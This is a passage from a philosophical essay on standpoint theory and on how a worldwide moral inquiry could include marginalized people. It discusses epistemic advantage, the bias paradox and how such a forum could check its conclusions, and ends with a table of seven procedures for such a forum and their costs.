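Jeong distinguishes two ways that bringing marginalized people into an inquiry could improve it. According to the *epistemic diversity thesis*, a mixed group does better because its members have different biases and bring different information. The *thesis of epistemic advantage*, another name for the inversion thesis, is that marginalized people can be better inquirers.

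The two theses can lead to different choices. If employers hold nine of a panel's ten seats, both theses support giving the last seat to a housekeeper. If housekeepers hold nine, the first thesis supports adding an employer and the second supports adding another housekeeper.

Jeong also distinguishes a strong version of epistemic advantage from a weak one. In the strong version, a marginalized background improves someone's ability to inquire across a whole field, once she has the same money and training as everyone else. In the weak version, it helps her notice some things in that field. Jeong thinks the weak version belongs under the diversity thesis, because a degree in statistics also helps people notice some things without making them better at the whole field.

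The first premise of the case against centralized inquiry is about *some* moral facts, so the case needs only the weak version. But diversity alone doesn't explain why a forum with few seats should prefer housekeepers to monks or chess champions, whose perspectives may be just as unusual. Jeong accepts that the weak version can give a reason for this preference, namely that marginalized people are especially good at detecting what power has distorted.

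Harding's proposal doesn't fit neatly under either thesis, because she ranks starting points rather than people. An employer who starts from the housekeeper's day might raise the right question even if no housekeeper is present. He might also misunderstand her day, and Harding wants marginalized people to help set the agenda.

### Who decides where to begin?

A forum can't begin from marginalized lives without deciding whose lives those are, and that decision may already assume an answer to part of the moral question under debate. In a debate about abortion, someone who thinks a fetus has the moral status of a child may regard it as the most powerless party and start there. Someone who rejects that view may start with pregnant women who had no say in the law.

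Facts about power often narrow the choice of starting point. People can find out who can dismiss whom, and whom the authorities have consulted, without first deciding who is right. The housekeeper's position qualifies as a starting point on these grounds even if her arrangement turns out to be just. Since a starting point supplies only questions, the forum on abortion can use both and judge the answers later.

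Some circularity remains. An agenda has limited room, so questions from one starting point will displace others. Harding also claims that values that advance democracy have led to less distorted beliefs than other values. This would prove little if only people with those values judged what counts as distorted. But a forum with no rule about where to begin also starts from a moral view, usually that of whoever drew up the agenda. If the organizers must state and defend their choice, others can at least dispute it.

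### The bias paradox

Longino and the political theorist Susan Hekman raised a different problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "bias paradox". Standpoint theorists say that some standpoints are better than others, but if all knowledge depends on the knower's social position, nobody has a neutral place from which to compare them.

Harding replies that giving up neutrality doesn't make all claims equally good, any more than it makes a flat earth as credible as a round one. That is true, but it doesn't explain how to compare standpoints. To explain this, the philosopher Kristina Rolin argues that the paradox arises only if standards must rest on foundations independent of anyone's position, and that inquirers instead rely on "default entitlements", beliefs they may hold until someone gives a reason to doubt them.

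For example, a family says that its housekeeper has her evenings free, and she says she doesn't. Both sides trust her phone's call log, which shows that the family rang on 25 of the last 30 evenings. Nobody needs a neutral position to see that her account is better on this point. If the family shows that the log is faulty, both sides will need other evidence.

The problem is harder when the default belief is itself mistaken, as when judges assumed that a supervisor's advances were a private matter. On Rolin's view, people can challenge such a belief too, but someone has to be present to do so and the forum has to be willing to reconsider. Her answer to the paradox therefore works only while the forum's standards remain open to challenge.

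### Can a moral inquiry check its answers?

Harding developed strong objectivity for the sciences, where evidence sometimes settles a dispute regardless of people's politics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes archaeologists who paid attention to gender when they studied netting, basketry and skeletal remains. Their work widened the range of evidence and led to a re-examination of established hypotheses. A purely moral dispute may have no such evidence to settle it.

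The study of poverty falls somewhere in between. No measurement can determine what belongs in the concept of poverty, and Walker called the idea of getting it right "somewhat farcical". But the participants could still check each dimension they proposed. Marianne de Laat, another coordinator, explains that they took it back to separate groups, which asked whether it was true for them and looked for examples from their own countries.

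A moral forum could do the same with principles, by asking people in different positions for cases that a principle gets wrong. If someone proposed that an employer doesn't wrong a worker if he pays her for every hour, the housekeeper could offer her own life as a counterexample. Others might accept her description of her life and still see nothing wrong with it. This kind of check also depends on who takes part. Environmental damage was dropped from the list because the other countries' teams didn't find it important, but their judgment is weak evidence that it isn't part of poverty in Bangladesh. The people conducting a moral inquiry may therefore be able to find some of their mistakes without ever being able to tell whether they have found them all.

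### Seven procedures and what they cost

A worldwide forum could turn these ideas into rules. The table lists seven such rules and the failure each is meant to prevent. Nobody has tried any of them in a binding worldwide moral inquiry, because there has never been one.

| Procedure | Failure it targets | Main cost | Tried or proposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected groups set part of the agenda | Nobody asks the right question | Someone must choose the groups, and other questions wait | Tried locally, as when Flint's residents chose what to investigate |
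| Funded separate arenas | People can't compare experiences or speak safely | Money and time, and some groups grow more extreme | Tried, in the poverty study and the broadband panel |
| A duty to answer unfamiliar claims | Listeners ignore what fits no category | Staff time, and floods of frivolous claims | Proposed; governments answer some popular petitions |
| Published minority reports | A summary drops dissent | Less clarity, and less reason to compromise | Tried in courts, as dissenting opinions |
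| Outside audit of summaries | A drafter misunderstands a speaker | Expense, and auditors may share the drafter's assumptions | Tried by researchers on AI summaries; proposed as a routine duty |
| Several independent inquiries | A shared assumption goes unnoticed | Duplicated work, and answers that conflict | Tried in part, by the six national poverty teams |
| Decisions that can be reopened | The forum learns of a mistake too late | Uncertainty, and repeated disputes | Tried for ordinary laws; only proposed for choices about humanity's long-term future |

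The duty to answer may be feasible. If one person in 10,000 submitted a claim each year, a population of eight billion would produce 800,000 claims. If five readers spent two hours each on every claim, the forum would need eight million hours of work a year, or about 4,700 full-time staff. Existing petition systems are a poor model because they usually require many signatures. Britain's government promises a reply only to petitions with 10,000. A new moral claim may have only one supporter, and she may need help to state it. The forum could require its readers to restate each claim in words the claimant accepts before they reject it. An auditor could apply the same test to summaries.

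Running several inquiries is useful only if they are independent. The poverty teams shared a framework, but each had considerable freedom, and two of the 71 dimensions appeared in only one country. A study confined to France would have found neither. Both lost their status as dimensions when the teams merged their lists. Most of the teams also published national reports, which work somewhat like minority reports because readers can go back to what, for example, Bangladesh's team found.

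A minority report matters most when someone can still act on it. In 1896 Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only member of the US Supreme Court to dissent when it upheld racial segregation on trains. His opinion remained on record, and the Court was still free to rule differently, as it did in 1954 when it ruled against segregation in public schools.

A forum would need a rule for when to reopen a decision. If any objection is enough, nobody can rely on the result. If reopening takes a majority, the people who misunderstood the housekeeper will decide whether they misunderstood her. An independent panel could order a new hearing when someone presents a claim that the first hearing didn't consider, although somebody would have to appoint the panel.

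None of this helps once people have acted on a decision they can't reverse. The forum could first try an irreversible policy in one place, or wait a fixed time between deciding and acting so that people could object. But a trial in one place won't reveal harms that appear only when everyone adopts the policy, and if the decision was right, some people who would have benefited may die during the wait.
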